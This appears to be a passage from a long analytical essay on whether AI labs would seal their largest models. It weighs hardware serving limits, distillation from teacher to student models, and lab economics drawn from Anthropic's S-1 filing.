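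The results are also sensitive to the assumptions. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 4 would halve every ceiling. The assumed threefold gain from speculative decoding looks optimistic, since Erdil's simulation found about a twofold gain for Llama 3.1 405B and less for a smaller model. With a twofold gain, each pass must finish within 25 milliseconds to meet the speed target. The GB200 pipeline then shrinks to one rack and 14 trillion parameters, Rubin's ceiling falls to about 41 trillion, and a GB300 rack with its memory full is too slow to meet the target. A lower speed target allows larger models. At 40 tokens per second, with the original threefold gain, five GB200 racks could serve a model of 69 trillion parameters. Nesov also left out the time spent on arithmetic and most networking delays, and expects real speeds closer to 60 tokens per second than 80.

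The larger of the two invented models described earlier has 10 trillion total parameters, of which 1.3 trillion are active. If half the memory holds weights, it needs 16 H100 servers, and the same formula gives about 18 tokens per second, even with the threefold gain. The smaller model, with a trillion parameters, needs two servers and reaches 100 tokens per second. On GB200 hardware, each model fits in one rack and can generate about 125 tokens per second with the memory full. A customer who found the larger model unbearably slow in 2024 might not notice a difference in speed between the two on the newer machines.

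### The squeeze of 2024

The last column of the table comes from a separate estimate of how large a model to train with each year's budget. The budget is split between making the model larger and training it on more text, and researchers call the best split compute-optimal. Based on published experiments, Nesov took the best ratio to be 120 tokens of training text per active parameter for a model that uses one in eight of its weights.

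Nesov assumed that a 2024 training run used 32,000 H100s for three months, or about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the best model would have had 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total. Servers at the time could handle a little over one trillion at the target speed. A lab had to train a model about a quarter of the ideal size or sell one that was slow and expensive. Nesov concluded that hardware constrained models most in 2024.

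This makes the commercial evidence from 2024 less useful than it looks, because Anthropic priced Claude 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet when the available machines were unusually bad at serving large models. Chinese labs have stayed closer to the limits of those machines. Nesov thinks they keep most models near a trillion total parameters because they design for older scale-up systems.

From 2025 onwards, the ceiling is well above the model size that training budgets imply. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 may have been an early model of the new size, released before enough racks existed to serve it. For 2028, Nesov assumes more sparsity, with one weight in 30 active, and a shortage of training text. The shortage makes the best model larger, because a lab without new text gets more from the same budget by adding parameters. These assumptions give a model with 240 trillion total parameters, 7.9 trillion of them active,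 which is still well below Kyber's ceiling. On this account, training compute limits the size of the largest models from then until at least 2031.

Labs do not publish their training budgets, and Nesov relied partly on rumours about GPT-4. One critic argued for a newer formula that favours more text per parameter as budgets grow, which would make all the later models smaller. Smaller models would be further below the ceiling, so the objection barely weakens the main finding.

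### What a 240-trillion-parameter model might cost

Nesov later estimated that the 2028 model would be priced at $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. The estimate was based on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic priced at $10 per million input tokens and which Nesov assumed to have 1.3 trillion active parameters. The 2028 model would have six times as many. Rubin chips do 3.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as GB200 chips, but Nesov expected their time to cost about 90 percent more, so each operation would be about 1.8 times cheaper. The input price would therefore rise by a factor of 6/1.8, or about 3.3, from $10 to $33. The output price is five times the input price, as is current practice.

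This calculation does not use the total number of parameters, which rises 24-fold between the two models while the price rises 3.3-fold. Some customers paid what Anthropic charged for Claude 3 Opus output, and at $165, output from the 2028 model would cost a little more than twice as much.

The estimate depends heavily on a guess about the size of Mythos 5. It also includes Anthropic's profit margin, which Nesov thought might exceed 70 percent, so the chips would cost much less. Scaling up the earlier estimate of $1.35 per million output tokens for a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters gives about $4.50. That figure assumes short contexts and plenty of customers.

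### Memory is expensive and scarce

The weights of a 240-trillion-parameter model take up 120 terabytes at 4 bits each, which fills the memory of nine GB200 racks. SemiAnalysis estimated that owning such a rack costs $134 an hour, so keeping one copy of the model in memory costs about $1,200 an hour, even when no one is using it. The trillion-parameter model's share of a rack costs $5 an hour. A service can spread the $1,200 over billions of tokens only if it has enough customers.

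Rising memory prices make this worse. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in May 2026 that HBM accounted for 63 percent of AI chips' component costs, up from 52 percent at the start of 2024. HBM's share of a rack's price is smaller because NVIDIA charges well above its costs, reporting a gross margin of about 75 percent for the quarter ending in October 2026. If its component costs resemble the average, HBM makes up roughly a sixth of what customers pay. Doubling the price of HBM would then add about 16 percent to the price of a rack, provided NVIDIA passed on only the extra cost. It may pass on more. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had led the company to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year.

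Memory's scarcity may matter more than its price. During Pope's lecture, Dwarkesh Patel cited a claim that the largest cloud companies were spending half their capital budgets on memory in 2026. Pope found this believable, though it is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's margin unless the figure includes a lot of ordinary server memory. Epoch AI estimated in October that all the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. When a company can't buy more memory, storing a giant model's weights leaves less room for customers' KV caches.

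Pope instead concluded from the shortage that designers could build chips with less HBM and still serve very large models, because a pipeline can divide the weights among racks. The limit would then be the KV caches, which a pipeline doesn't shrink.

### The largest racks may be late

NVIDIA's next rack design, Kyber, holds 144 chips, twice as many as the current design, Oberon. In March 2026 the company planned to start selling its Rubin Ultra chip in the second half of 2027, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026). SemiAnalysis (2026) reported that NVIDIA also announced two systems that month that would join several racks with optical links, NVL576 for Rubin Ultra and NVL1152 for the generation after it, Feynman.

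By July, SemiAnalysis said that Kyber would not ship until 2028, more than a year late. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) attributes the delay to a circuit board that manufacturers are struggling to make. NVIDIA wants the board, which is almost a square metre in area and 78 layers thick, to carry all the links between chips instead of more than 20,000 separate cables. SemiAnalysis also said that NVIDIA had abandoned a stopgap, two Oberon racks bolted back to back, because large customers disliked running them as a single unit. SemiAnalysis expected NVL576 to arrive late or in small numbers. NVIDIA had meanwhile cut Rubin Ultra from a planned four pieces of silicon per chip to two.

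NVIDIA's public replies have been brief. It told Tom's Hardware "Our roadmap is intact" without saying which roadmap it meant. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reported that NVIDIA denied the delay and that suppliers in Taiwan expected little effect on the company's chip plans. A week later, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, the 2026 generation, but did not address Kyber, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

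In its latest statements, from November 2026, NVIDIA announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack had shipped and that its roadmap was on track. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) gives the schedule as Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. It also reports that large cloud companies put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time its predecessor took. None of this contradicts SemiAnalysis, because NVIDIA could sell Rubin Ultra on time in Oberon racks and bring out Kyber a year later.

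Nesov's method gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a delay. Suppose Rubin Ultra comes only in Oberon racks, with two pieces of silicon per chip and as much memory for each piece as Nesov assumed. A rack would then hold about 28 terabytes, and four racks could serve 110 trillion parameters, less than half of what the 2028 model needs. A lab could instead train a less sparse model. With one weight in eight active, the same training budget leads to about 75 trillion total parameters, 9.4 trillion of them active. This model would fit, but it would cost about a fifth more per token than the sparser one and probably perform worse. The delay would therefore reduce quality and efficiency somewhat, but the lab could still sell very large models.

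### Google's head start

Some labs don't depend on NVIDIA for large scale-up systems. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, worked at rack scale even before the GB200, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Amazon and AMD have since developed their own rack systems. In *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, a Chinese account of the July posts, 龙 reported that SemiAnalysis thought Google's TPUv8i or AMD's MI500X could now overtake Rubin Ultra in scale-up system size.

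Patel suggested this head start might explain why Google's Gemini models had seemed ahead. Pope, who had left Google by then, was less sure. He thought the cause could equally be greater sparsity, better-designed experts or better training data.

We can check premise 1 against Google's experience. If small scale-up systems had been the main reason to sell small models, Google should have needed small models less than its rivals did, but it sold its distilled Flash models anyway. So some of the cost gap must come from something other than machine size.

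### The part of the gap that remains

On a GB200 rack, the weights of the 10-trillion-parameter model take up 37 percent of the memory, leaving room for far fewer customers than the small model has. On a Kyber rack as Nesov describes it, they would take up 5 percent. With 100,000 tokens of context per request and equal-sized KV caches, the large model could then handle about 15,000 requests at once and the small one 15,600. The large model's output tokens cost one and a half times as much as the small model's on the GB200 rack, but would cost only about 4 percent more on Kyber.

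Assuming equal caches favours the large model. Nesov expects the cache to grow roughly with the square root of the active parameters, which would make the large model's cache 3.6 times as big. Its long-context output would then cost nearly four times as much, even on a bigger rack.

A larger rack also doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. The large model needs 13 times as many operations as the small one to read a customer's text, whatever machine it runs on. Faster chips make those operations cheaper for both models, but the ratio stays the same.

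Larger racks thus remove most of the extra serving cost that comes with more total parameters, as long as the model has enough customers, but not the extra cost that comes with more active parameters. The extra cost of total parameters was highest in 2024 and has been shrinking since. The extra cost of active parameters is partly a design choice, because a lab can make a model sparser as it grows, so that active parameters increase more slowly than total parameters. A lab that does this gets a huge model it can afford to sell, and would give up real revenue by sealing it.

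## How small models are made, and what distillation keeps and loses

The argument's second premise is that a smaller model derived from the largest one keeps most of the largest model's commercial value. If so, a lab would give up little revenue by sealing the largest model, even if it could afford to sell it. Whether this holds depends first on how much of a large model's ability a developer can transfer to a small one, though a developer can also make a good small model without a large one.

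### Training a small model for longer

Over a model's life, six operations per active parameter for each training token and two for each served token add up to

lifetime compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × served tokens

Served tokens include those the model reads and those it writes. The number of parameters appears in both terms, so a smaller model uses less compute on every token it serves, but the developer has to train it on more text to make up for its size.

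Researchers usually measure the quality of a model's basic training by its loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token of unfamiliar text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for it, known by the name of their model Chinchilla:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 411 ÷ training tokens^0.28

The formula gives the cheapest way to train a model of a given quality, but it ignores the cost of serving. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds that cost. In one example, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to serve 2 trillion tokens.

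| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text needed for equal loss | 0.58 trillion tokens | 1.24 trillion tokens |
| Training compute (operations) | 4.5 × 10²² | 5.2 × 10²² |
| Compute to serve 2 trillion tokens | 5.2 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Lifetime compute | 9.7 × 10²² | 8.0 × 10²² |

The smaller model costs more to train but 17 percent less overall. Its total cost drops below the larger model's after about 600 billion served tokens, and DeepSeek's customers sent and received more than that in one day in February 2025. The saving grows with use. For 10 trillion served tokens, Sardana and colleagues would replace a 30-billion-parameter model with a 13.6-billion-parameter one trained on 2.84 times as much text, saving 28 percent.

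The savings are larger in dollars, because chips do arithmetic much less efficiently when writing tokens than in training. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 percent of their top speed in training and 1 percent when writing tokens. On those assumptions, a developer expecting 17.5 billion requests could spend $4.5 million on a model with 8.6 billion parameters instead of $10.8 million on one with 30 billion. DeepSeek's chips later reached about 7 percent when writing tokens, so a large service today would save less.

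To check that small models keep improving with more text, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 of them on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss never levelled off, though it fell more slowly than formulas fitted to shorter training runs predict. The Chinchilla formula implies that even with unlimited text, a model needs about 1.3 billion parameters to match the 13-billion-parameter model in the table, because the parameter term alone would put a smaller model above the target loss. Extra text can therefore allow at most about a tenfold reduction in size in this case, and the real limit is probably tighter.

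In the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture, Reiner Pope estimated how far labs now take this. The estimate included reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Those attempts also cost less with a smaller model. Pope assumed that a lab keeps its total bill lowest by spending about equally on training on text, RL and serving. This is only a heuristic, but it implies that a model should train on roughly as many tokens as it will later serve.

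Pope guessed that a leading model serves 50 million tokens per second for two months before a successor replaces it, or over 200 trillion tokens in total. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla research (20 training tokens per parameter) gives 2 trillion training tokens. If labs train on about as many tokens as their models serve, they would be using about 100 times as much text as the rule suggests. Pope warned that the estimate has big error bars. Nesov uses 120 tokens per active parameter for sparse models, which would reduce the excess to about 17-fold.

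A model made this way isn't derived from a larger one. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter, and anyone with enough text and chips could do something similar without owning a larger model. A lab that mostly sells small models may do so because it has many customers. It may have no giant model to keep sealed, and would then have to train one specially if it wanted a teacher.

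The two routes overlap in practice. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). For Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, that is about 9,000 tokens per parameter. Earlier Qwen models had written trillions of those tokens, in the form of textbooks, questions and code. Alibaba then distilled its smaller models from its larger ones. A lab that runs short of human text could likewise use a strong model to write additional training text.

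### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest kind of distillation uses only the teacher's text. The developer gives the teacher a set of problems, collects its answers, perhaps throws out the wrong ones, and trains the student to predict the answers token by token. The teacher isn't needed once the text exists, so the developer could train the student outside the facility where the teacher is sealed.

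In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs* (2024), Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues at Microsoft used Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions as students. They gave the teacher long, carefully written prompts that made it reason in steps, and trained the students to reach the same answers from short, plain prompts. The students are cheaper to run because they are smaller and their prompts are shorter. On some datasets, the students equalled or beat the teacher's accuracy. But they were trained separately for each task, such as summarising or answering multiple-choice questions, and no output was longer than 1,024 tokens.

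The second kind is distillation in the traditional sense, in which the student learns the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. (Qwen3 has 151,669 to choose from.) Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 6 percent, and most other words practically nothing. The teacher's text would contain only the word "Canberra", while its probabilities also show which mistakes are plausible and how sure it is. For each token, training then minimises

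− sum over the vocabulary of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities agree. This takes more data per token than plain text and works most simply when both models divide text into the same tokens.

In both kinds, the student trains on text it didn't write, but in use it has to continue its own. A poor step early in a solution can lead to a situation that the teacher's examples didn't cover, and the student hasn't been trained to recover from it.

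On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write first. The student attempts a problem, the teacher reads the attempt, and at each position the developer compares the probabilities that the two models gave to the next token. Training then minimises

sum over the vocabulary of student's probability × log (student's probability ÷ teacher's probability)

averaged over the attempt. This quantity, called the reverse KL divergence, is large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers very unlikely. The student therefore gets corrections exactly where it tends to go wrong.

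Developers often train the student first on the teacher's text and then on its own attempts. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a student with 4 billion parameters first trained on 20,000 solutions by a teacher with 30 billion. The student then made four attempts at each of 50,000 further problems, and the teacher scored all 200,000 attempts.

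The teacher only does prefill, so most of the time is spent on the student's writing. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that replacing one small teacher with three models made each training step only 20 percent longer, though a giant teacher would take up a larger share of the time. The teacher has to stay available throughout training. If it is sealed, either the student must train inside the facility, or its attempts must be sent in and the scores sent out.

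### A tenth of the cost of reinforcement learning

On-policy distillation competes with RL, since both train a model on its own attempts. RL usually yields one piece of information per attempt, such as whether the final answer was right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this amount stays the same however long the attempt is, while a teacher's feedback grows with every token. If the student writes 10,000 tokens and gets the answer wrong, RL alone doesn't show where the mistake was.

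Alibaba compared RL with on-policy distillation by using each to continue training on mathematics and programming, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on teachers' text. The model scored 67.6 percent after RL and 74.4 percent after on-policy distillation on AIME'24, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school mathematics competition. RL used 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip), and distillation used 1,800.

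The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher. Alibaba had already trained Qwen3-32B and the sparse Qwen3-235B-A22B through four stages, two of them RL, and used these models to teach the six smaller ones. A lab without a teacher would have to pay for one before distillation could save it anything. Both runs also began from a model that had already learned from a teacher, so neither shows how well a small model could do without one.

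The experiment is still good evidence for part of premise 2. Once expensive RL on a large model has produced a good way of reasoning, a lab can pass it on to a small model cheaply. A lab that regularly releases families of models would have a strong reason to keep a large model as a teacher, whether or not it also sold that model.

### When a teacher is worth its cost

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation at an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Working mainly at Apple, they trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned by matching their teachers' probabilities. The researchers could predict a student's loss to within about 1 percent from the student's size, the amount of text it trained on and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size mattered only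 through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time worked as well as a large one with the same loss.

The cost of distillation has up to three parts:

training the student = 6 × student parameters × student tokens

running the teacher = 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens

training the teacher = 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

If a suitable teacher already exists, distillation produces a student of a given quality with less compute than ordinary training, up to a point. Busbridge and colleagues give the example of a student with 500 million parameters that needed about three quarters of the usual compute, and one with 10 billion that needed about half. (They attribute these savings to the case where the lab also trains the teacher. That contradicts the paragraph before it, so the label is probably a slip.)

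With a large enough budget, ordinary training catches up with distillation. The budget needed rises with the size of the student, so a lab training a very small model on a vast amount of text gains least from a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues explain that distillation helps a small model reach its limit sooner but doesn't change what a network of that size can represent. The floor on error that the Chinchilla formula implies for ordinary training would then apply to distilled models too, at least for predicting text.

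When a lab has to train the teacher as well and wants only one student, ordinary training is cheaper than distillation. A teacher makes economic sense if the lab spreads its cost over several students or has other uses for it. A sealed model has fewer other uses because it can't earn money directly from customers, though it could still help with the lab's own research. If a model ends up being used only as a teacher, as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was, the lab has to justify its whole cost by the value of its students.

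The calculations also suggest that the best teacher may not be a giant model. For a lab that pays for all three parts, the ideal teacher size increases with the budget until the teacher is slightly larger than the student, then levels off, because the teacher has to process every token the student trains on. Beyond that point, the lab does better to train the teacher for longer. A lab that already has a giant model can still use it as the teacher, but teaching a single small model would not justify building one.

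In the experiments, students improved with stronger teachers up to a point, beyond which stronger teachers produced worse students. This effect is called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simple mathematical model in which the teacher and the student each combine a set of basic patterns, and the teacher has more of them. Both have a limited total strength to divide among their patterns. As the teacher learns more patterns, it puts some of its strength into ones the student doesn't have, leaving less for the patterns they share, so the student copies a weaker version of those.

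The right teacher therefore depends on the student. In one set of experiments, a student with 198 million parameters did better with any of the teachers than with ordinary training, but a student with 1.8 billion did better only with the teachers that had the largest training budget. As models for sale grow, they can use stronger teachers, so the capacity gap doesn't rule out learning from a very large one. Busbridge and colleagues also mention earlier research in which developers got round the gap by distilling first into a medium-sized model and then into a small one. A lab could do the same inside its sealed facility.

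These findings come from models that are tiny by current standards and were trained only on English web pages. Most of them did little better than chance on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, and none learned from a teacher's written answers alone. The findings are most reliable for basic text prediction. They don't contradict Alibaba's experience with later training, where the student model learns a method of solving problems and RL is the expensive alternative.

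### Teachers no bigger than their students

Premise 2 relies on distillation to make a model cheaper, but in 2026 many labs also used it to combine several models of the same size. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of that year's technical reports, explains that RL in one subject tends to damage skills a model gained in another. Labs therefore make several copies of a model, use RL to train each as a specialist in one subject, and merge the specialists through on-policy distillation. The student attempts problems from all the subjects, and the specialist in the relevant subject scores each attempt.

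According to the survey, DeepSeek made its V4 models this way, with separate experts for each domain. NVIDIA used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Chinese model GLM-5 learned from an earlier version of itself to recover abilities it had lost in later stages of training. The company Cursor put a hint into the prompt of its coding model, Composer 2.5, and then trained the same model to behave as if it had the hint when it did not.

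None of these students costs less to serve than its teacher. The specialists are usually worse than the student at most things, so a company would have little reason to sell them or to seal them as its most capable model. When a lab reports that it used distillation, that doesn't show that a larger model exists. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) introduces the transfer from a large model to a small one as just "another practical usage" of the on-policy method.

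Labs still use distillation in the older way. Hugging Face notes that Google trained its small open Gemma 3 models with a larger teacher model, and infers that Gemma 4 was trained similarly. Labs rarely publish comparisons between a product and the specific teacher model used to train it.

### What the students lose

Alibaba is an exception, because it released two teachers and six students and ran much the same tests on all of them. This table compares the smaller teacher, Qwen3-32B, with three of the students. All the models could reason at length before answering, and the scores are percentages or marks out of 100.

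| Test | 32B (teacher) | 8B | 4B | 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 97.2 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 77.6 |
| Harder mathematics (AIME'24) | 81.4 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 10.7 |
| AIME'24 in 55 languages | 75.0 | 65.4 | 60.7 | 7.8 |
| Using software tools (BFCL) | 70.3 | 68.1 | 65.9 | 46.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 65.7 | 57.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 68.4 | 62.0 | 55.9 | 27.9 |
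| Regional knowledge in 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 73.7 | 67.8 | 61.8 | 35.9 |
| Creative writing | 81.0 | 75.0 | 61.1 | 30.6 |

The 4-billion-parameter student has an eighth of the teacher's parameters. The two are practically level on MATH-500, but nearly every good model scores around 97 percent on that test, so it can't show much of a difference. The student is 7.6 points behind on AIME'24, and 14.3 points behind when the questions come in 55 languages instead of one. It is about 12 points behind on science, regional knowledge and programming, and 20 points behind on creative writing.

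The gaps on GPQA and INCLUDE fit the DeepSeek-V4 report's finding that models with more parameters retain more facts. A method for solving equations is useful in thousands of problems, so a student model gets plenty of practice at it, but a fact about Georgian school exams may come up only once in training, and a small model has less room to store it. The 0.6-billion-parameter student does little better on GPQA than random guessing among four answers.

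The Qwen3 report also contains scores for an older case of distillation from text alone. DeepSeek had used its 671-billion-parameter R1 model to write worked solutions, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The student came within about six points of R1 on GPQA (65.2 against 71.5). The gaps were larger on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions (71.8 against 91.8), and on Arena-Hard, which tests general requests from users (60.6 against 92.3). R1's solutions taught the student how to reason, but its knowledge of China still came from Llama's earlier training, and training on worked solutions left it much weaker than R1 at ordinary requests.

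The most encouraging pair for premise 2 is Alibaba's larger teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, and its sparse student Qwen3-30B-A3B. The student uses 3 billion active parameters instead of 22 billion, so it needs about a seventh of the arithmetic per token. It scored 65.8 on GPQA against the teacher's 71.1, 91.0 against 95.6 on Arena-Hard, and 69.1 against 70.8 on the use of tools. It was actually better at following precise instructions. The difference was larger on difficult new material, with 70.9 against 81.5 on the 2025 edition of AIME. (Alibaba doesn't specify which of the two teachers it used for which student.)

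These figures measure the difference between two finished models, which isn't exactly what distillation lost. To separate the effect of the teacher from the effect of size, Alibaba would have had to also train each small model without a teacher and rerun every test. The RL comparison comes closest, but it covers only mathematics and programming. Some of the measurements are also rough. For INCLUDE, Alibaba used only a tenth of the questions to save time, so a difference of a point or two means little, but a 12-point difference is probably meaningful.

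The largest uncertainty is about long tasks. In its tests, Alibaba limited most answers to 32,768 tokens and those on AIME to 38,912. It allowed a 64,000-token context for the longest tool-use tests, but a coding agent's working history can reach 100,000 tokens, and an agent working for hours may use many times that. Small differences in reliability matter more over such lengths. If any uncorrected mistake ruins a 100-step job, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such jobs, while a model at 98 percent finishes 13 percent, even though the two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which might narrow the gap, or widen it if the larger model is also better at repairs.

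## When a lab earns more from the smaller model

The third premise is that labs already sell derivatives rather than their largest models, supposedly because large models cost so much to serve that smaller ones earn more. But a model that costs more to serve can still be more profitable if customers pay enough extra for its quality. Which model earns more also depends on whether the lab has idle chips or needs every chip it can get.

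### Cost, price and margin

The cost of a token is what the lab spends to produce it, which is mostly chip time. The price is what the customer pays. The margin is the share of the price left after the cost:

margin = (price − cost) ÷ price

On a rack the developer owned, the hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model cost about $1.35 per million output tokens to serve, and the 1-trillion-parameter one cost about 10 cents. Suppose the lab charges $10 per million tokens for the large model and $5 for the small one. The large model then earns more profit per million tokens, $8.65 compared with $4.90, but has a lower margin, 86.5 percent compared with 98 percent.

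### With chips to spare

A lab with idle chips has already bought them or owes rent on them regardless of use. The relevant measure is then profit per token, and the lab gains from any new customer who pays more than the extra cost of serving the model.

That extra cost is well below $1.35, because most of the $1.35 pays for the machine. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. With the building cost spread over five years, running costs are about a tenth of the total, so the large model's extra cost might be nearer 14 cents per million tokens. Small batches also matter less, because the chip time they waste would have gone unused anyway.

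Some buyers of the large model would otherwise have bought the small one. Counting full costs, when such a customer switches to the large model, the lab gives up $4.90 per million tokens and gains $8.65. The lab would lose from the switch only if it charged less than $6.25 per million tokens for the large model. A lab with idle chips therefore has good reason to sell its largest model at almost any price customers are likely to pay, and would lose significant profit by sealing it.

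### When chips are scarce

If every chip is busy, each hour spent serving the large model is an hour taken from the small one. The lab should compare what an hour of chip time brings in:

revenue per chip-hour = price per token × tokens per chip-hour

The hour costs the same whichever model is running, so cost drops out of the comparison. The large model earns more only if

price of large ÷ price of small > tokens per chip-hour from small ÷ tokens per chip-hour from large

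The cost of a token is the hourly cost divided by the number of tokens produced in an hour, so the model with the higher percentage margin always earns more per hour. In the example, the small model has a margin of 98 percent and the large one 86.5 percent, so the small model earns more per hour even though it makes less on each token.

Whether the large model can earn more at twice the price depends heavily on what customers use it for. To keep the numbers simple, suppose one GB200 rack always produces 100 million tokens an hour with the large model. The ratios in the table come from the earlier estimates for that rack, and the prices are still $10 and $5 per million output tokens.

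| Work | Small-model tokens per large-model token | Small model earns per hour | Large model earns per hour | Price the large model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short contexts | 13 | $6,500 | $1,000 | $65 |
| 100,000-token contexts, large model's KV cache 3.6 times as big | 5.5 | $2,750 | $1,000 | $27.50 |
| 100,000-token contexts, equal KV caches | 1.5 | $750 | $1,000 | $7.50 |

The large model earns much less than the small one on short contexts. It earns a third more on long contexts if its cache is no bigger than the small model's. On a Kyber rack, with equal caches, the large model would earn more even if its price were only slightly higher.

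The table covers only output. For input, the large model still needs 13 times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek used about 42 percent of its servers for input and the rest for output. If the small model's racks divided their time the same way, the large model would need about 6.3 times as much chip time for the same work, even in the table row most favourable to it (0.42 × 13 + 0.58 × 1.5). At twice the small model's price, it would earn less per hour of chip time.

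All this assumes the lab can sell everything the small model produces. To earn $6,500 an hour from short contexts, it must sell 1.3 billion tokens an hour at $5 per million. If customers want only 150 million, the small model brings in $750, and the lab would earn more by giving the next rack to the large one.

### Renting another rack

A lab that runs out of chips can usually rent more. SemiAnalysis put the retail rent of a GB200 rack at $288 an hour. The large model earns $1,000 an hour in every row of the table, so renting a rack to sell it would bring in $712 an hour after rent. The lab would gain this even at short contexts, where the small model would earn far more on the same rack, because it can rent a rack for each model.

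The ratio condition therefore matters only when a lab can't get enough chips for both models at a worthwhile price. Otherwise, scarcity raises the cost of serving, and the lab should sell the large model whenever it earns more per hour than the rent on the last rack the lab hired. People who argue that scarce chips push labs towards small models need to show that labs can't get the chips, or that the chips are so expensive that the large model can't cover the rent.

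### Expensive chips at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and the research firm Sacra.

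| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity. It fell mainly because of expensive short-term contracts. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's compute bill for the quarter went to capacity under short-term commitments, which the company said costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. A company with many idle chips would have little reason to pay extra for more at short notice.

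Anthropic has also rented computing capacity from a competitor. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use the data centres where SpaceX trains its Grok models. Either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has called the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warned that its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could put their own needs first (quoted in Forlini).

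So Anthropic was short of chips at the prices it had planned to pay, but it could still buy more, and its compute bill rose by about 75% in one quarter. It looks more like a lab that can rent another rack than one that has to choose between its models. The warning about suppliers concerns a possible future in which labs can't buy extra capacity, and the ratio condition would then apply in full.

Revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the models rather than a chip shortage. On this account, people disliked several releases of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and Anthropic's data-retention rules put some customers off its Fable model. If so, weak demand held Anthropic back at least as much as limited supply. Nolan also reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by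 about $600 million between the two quarters. A company that has to turn customers away rarely cuts its prices, though some of the discounts may have secured long-term commitments. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to large customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum spends.

### Research as a rival customer

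Chips that serve customers could instead run experiments or train the next model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third of that went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development.

Kahn puts the cost of serving tokens over those six months at $2.4 billion and revenue at $16.28 billion, so each dollar of serving compute brought in almost $7. If Anthropic could have sold many more tokens at the same prices, moving chips from research to serving would have quickly made it a lot of money. It kept most of its chips in research, so either it had already met most of the demand at those prices, or it expected each dollar spent on research to be worth more than $7.

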